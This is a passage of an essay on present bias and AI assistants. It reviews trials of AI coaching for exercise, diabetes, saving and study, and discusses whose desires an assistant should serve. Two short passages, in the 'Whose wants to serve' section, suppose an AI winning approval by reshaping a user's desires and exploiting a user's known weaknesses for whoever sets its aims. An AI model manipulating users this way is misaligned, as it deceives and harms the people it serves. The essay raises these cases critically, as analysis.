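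The coach helps Ana much less if she can take the same lesson any evening and lose nothing by waiting. With the coach's help, she values today's lesson at 6 − 5, or 1, but tomorrow's at 0.75 × (8 − 5), or 2.25. If she is naive, she keeps putting it off, as she did with the gym. Making the lesson easier doesn't change this unless it takes no effort. An assistant that can teach at any hour makes lessons more convenient, but it also removes a reason to start now.

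AI might also change the benefit. If Ana's phone can translate for her husband's family as they speak, Portuguese may be worth only 4 units to her. Even in the long run, the class would then be worth less than its total cost of 5, and she could sensibly drop it. Researchers who counted how many people learn languages would see a decline, but akrasia would not be the cause.

### Trials of AI coaching for exercise and health

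Researchers have begun to test whether AI can in practice lower effort or remind people at the right time. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) enrolled 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers who reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. The researchers, most of them at Google, did not pay participants. One group received no messages. The others received one message a day for 60 days, chosen at random, by a fixed rule based on what each person had said kept them from being active, or by a learning algorithm. The algorithm searched for the kind of message and the time of day that would most increase a person's steps over the next 24 hours.

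In the first month, people in the algorithm's group increased their walking by 296 steps a day more than those who received no messages. In the second month, the difference was 210 steps, about 4% of what participants had walked before the study, and the algorithm's advantage over random messages was no longer statistically significant. The analysis covers only the 57% of participants who met the entry criteria and wore their trackers often enough, so it may leave out many who lost interest.

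The algorithm was designed to increase participants' step counts, not their approval of its messages. Participants could rate each message with a thumbs up or down, but these ratings were not among the algorithm's most important inputs. It therefore served an aim that people had signed up for rather than following their momentary choices.

Conversational AI coaches have had mixed results. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire or with no help. Two weeks later, the coach group rated their progress at an average of 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.02 for the group with no help. The questionnaire group averaged 3.34, not significantly different from the coach group.

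The coach did make people feel more accountable for their progress than the questionnaire did. This might be a real advantage, because people who expect someone to check on them may work harder. But they may also be more inclined to report progress, and the researchers relied entirely on those reports. The analysis also included only 323 people, 62% of those who started.

Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, gave 54 people a fitness app for four weeks, either with or without an AI coach, and measured their exercise with wearable devices. The share of people who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled in both groups, and people with the coach were no more active than the others. But they enjoyed exercise more, believed more strongly in its benefits and blamed themselves less for missing a goal. The study was too small to detect a modest difference in activity,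 and enjoyment might matter more later, since it would make each session feel like less effort. People with the coach also spent more than five times as long in the app, so a company that judged the coach by that measure would have considered it a great success.

Older chatbots with scripted replies seem to have been quite effective at getting people to walk more. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) cites reviews in which they added an average of 735 steps a day across 19 trials. It also notes that the longer-term effects of coaches based on newer language models are largely unexplored.

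The longest randomised trial here assigned 368 adults at risk of diabetes to a year with either Sweetch, an automated app that tailors its prompts to each user, or a programme with human coaches. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group met a combined goal for weight, activity and blood sugar. In *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026) report that more people started the automated programme (93% against 83%) and completed it (64% against 50%), but this did not lead to better results. It was the only randomised trial among the 11 studies they reviewed.

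Matching human coaches at a fraction of the cost would be a considerable achievement, but interest in the app faded over the year. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, found that the median participant opened it on 98 days in 11 months. They also found that 29% of people agreed that the personalised notifications had helped, compared with 50% for the digital bathroom scale.

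### Saving, studying and single tasks

AI seems to help with tasks people need to do only once, such as filling in a form. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave some households access to a chatbot to help them appeal their property tax, and 78% of those households started a conversation with it. Access raised the share who filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%, though the increase was smaller among less advantaged households.

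There is less evidence that AI gets people to save. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of people to write requests for advice, put these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen if people followed its answers for life. In the simulation, people built up larger savings buffers. But this assumes that they follow the advice, which someone with present bias may fail to do. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that half of Americans say they use AI for financial advice, but that very little is known about whether they act on it.

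Experiments suggest that people act on some advice but not all. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants changed their pension investments substantially in response to an AI's recommendation, but mainly by taking more or less risk, and their returns for the risk they took did not reliably improve. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) tested whether conversations with an AI correct misconceptions about money, but measured only people's beliefs, not their saving. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice to another person's, but neither changed how much they gave.

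Reminders alone barely increase saving. Kellogg Insight's *Can Email Reminders Help Fix the Savings Crisis?* describes a campaign at a large bank in which 9.93% of customers who received emails made a one-time deposit in a given month, versus 9.88% of those who didn't.

An assistant could at least give students a reason to start work early. *Reducing Procrastination on Programming Assignments via Optional Early Feedback* (2025) found that more students started their assignments early when they could get feedback before the deadline, but grades were no better overall. Students who used the feedback did better than those who did not, but they had chosen to use it and may already have been more motivated.

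### Asking for help is also a choice

Almost everyone in the coaching trials had volunteered, so they had already acted on their aspiration at least once. Lalani and colleagues point out that fewer than 1% of eligible American adults join any diabetes prevention programme, even though digital versions are available. A coach that works for people who enrol may do little for people who don't.

The optimist can reply that an easy offer attracts many more people, as the tax chatbot did, and that one good moment is sometimes enough, because an AI that acts on it can make later choices easier. If Ana decides on Sunday to save more, an AI can fill in the form while she still wants to, and her employer will deduct the money every month. If she decides to learn Portuguese, it can enrol her in a class, pay the fee and tell her husband's family that she is coming to practise on Friday.

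This seems the best version of the defence. It works very well for pensions, where Ana has nothing more to do, but less well for Portuguese, because nobody else can learn it for her. On Monday the assistant will also help her cancel the class.

### People who learn in spite of temptation

People already have television, games and phones, and they still learn languages and train as nurses. They also seem to get better at resisting temptation as they age. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites longitudinal studies that find personality changes across adulthood consistent with more self-control and more long-term thinking.

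This is a good objection to the prediction that people will stop developing. It is weaker against the claim that they will develop more slowly, since we don't know how much more they would have learned with fewer temptations. People with perfect self-control would probably spend less time on their phones, but they might not spend that time studying. Many people also learn because a school or employer requires it, and such requirements would still push Ana to study even if her assistant did not.

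Kanwal and Tran raise a different difficulty: people form and revise their wants partly through using technology. Ana might come to love Portuguese after a year with a good coach, or stop caring about it after a year of superb entertainment. If she stopped caring, the gap between what she aspires to and what she does would close, and a survey that measured only the gap would record an improvement.

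### Whose wants to serve

A developer worried about this might decide that the assistant should serve something deeper than Ana's latest request. *The self-unalignment problem*, which draws mostly on Jan Kulveit's ideas, explains that this is hard because every way of dealing with a person's conflicting desires has drawbacks.

If the assistant serves Ana's choices, it neglects the desires she repeatedly fails to act on. A capable system may also learn how her conflicting desires produce her choices, and discover that it can win more approval by changing those desires. For instance, it could talk her out of caring about Portuguese, and she would then be content to watch videos every evening.

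The AI could instead try to serve all the parts of Ana, perhaps by working out what each would want with more time to think and finding a bargain between them. But nobody knows whether the result would resemble the balance she has now. Aims that are easier to work out might gain an unfair advantage, and it is much easier to calculate what would amuse her tonight than what it would mean to belong to a Portuguese family.

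An AI could serve Ana's reflective self instead, but her opinions about which desires should win may also conflict, and there may be several stable ways to resolve those conflicts. Coherent extrapolated volition, a well-known proposal, is roughly that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit thinks this addresses the right problem but is far from a definition engineers could use. If Ana's considered judgement is mistaken, as Emily's was about chemistry, an AI that enforced it would keep her doing something she ought to quit.

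Paternalism is also a danger. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) study how someone could steer a present-biased person by removing some options and adding others. In their example, an engineer called Bob has a β of 0.5, so while he is working on a project, he values the reward of 36 for finishing it at 18. His manager, Alice, wants him to include a careful evaluation.

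The thorough route has three stages that cost 10 each. To Bob this feels like 10 + (0.5 × 20), or 20, so he would rather abandon the project. He prefers a shortcut with stages of 10, 2 and 10, which feels like 16. If Alice blocks the shortcut, he chooses another route without the evaluation, with stages of 10, 8 and 8, which feels like 18. He does the evaluation only if Alice also adds a link to it, costing 1, from the end of that route's first stage. Bob starts on the easier route, and when he reaches the link, he takes it because it feels slightly better than carrying on (11 against 12).

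The example shows that blocking one temptation may send a person to the next. It is also troubling because Bob's final route costs him 31 in total, while the shortcut, which was best by his own long-run criterion, would have cost 22. Alice used his bias to get him to do what she wanted rather than correcting it. An assistant that knows Ana's weaknesses could likewise use them to serve whoever sets its aims.

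AI can push people toward better or worse choices. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest.

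### What developers say they aim at

Leading developers say they do not want an AI that merely follows momentary choices. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They want Claude to consider people's immediate desires, the goals behind those desires, and people's "long-term flourishing". They warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and say Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

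Their test for acceptable reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can just supply it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. For example, if Ana has told Claude that she is learning Portuguese, Claude should presumably hesitate before doing her exercises for her.

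OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the models should aim to benefit the user, not to increase revenue, or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help people make their own best decisions, which involves trying to understand their goals and giving critical feedback without steering them towards an agenda.

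Both companies also want to avoid paternalism. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and describe moralising as disrespectful. If Ana asks for videos at eight on Monday, an assistant that followed these principles would probably mention her class, then find her something to watch if she insisted. That is a sensible way to treat an adult, but mentioning the class is a reminder, and reminders have had small effects.

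Stated aims don't guarantee results either. Askell and colleagues say that Claude may not always behave as they intend, and companies that also train on users' ratings may reward answers that please people at the time. An assistant might also lack information about how far ahead a particular person wants to look. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that some models chose larger, later rewards when told to think about the future, but only partly adjusted their choices to who the person was or where they lived. Newer models may adjust better, particularly if they have access to what a user has told them before.

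### From gyms and pensions to a lifetime with AI

Researchers have found preference reversals with tedious tasks, snacks and phones as well as gyms. A more capable AI would not by itself make people less impatient. We can therefore expect that people whose AI follows their latest request will sometimes get less of what they had planned.

The evidence is a much weaker guide to how large the effect will be. Neither a gym nor the sofa at home changes every evening to suit each person, but a far more capable AI could change the effort, the competing pleasure and the benefit all at once. It could also correct Ana's forecasts by telling her how many of her last twelve planned lessons she took. Today's coaches have produced small gains, but a daily message on a phone is different from a tutor who makes Portuguese as enjoyable as the videos. The trials also tested help without improving the entertainment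 that competed with it.

The pension evidence is a reason for caution about projecting short-run effects over a lifetime. The gains from automatic enrolment shrank over five years, and many late savers caught up by themselves. Early losses may shrink too, so someone who spends a year watching videos may make up for it later. But Ana can't learn in one weekend what she would have learned from a year of conversations, whereas a saver can catch up by paying in more. Her loss may also grow through habit, since the phone experiment suggests that using apps more makes people want them more.

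Most of this evidence also comes from adults who formed their aspirations before they had an AI to ask. They had struggled with a language or an instrument and had seen other people succeed. We can use records of their gym visits and pension contributions to estimate how often such people fall short of their aims, but not to predict what aims a child would form if she had always had an assistant that gave her what she asked for.
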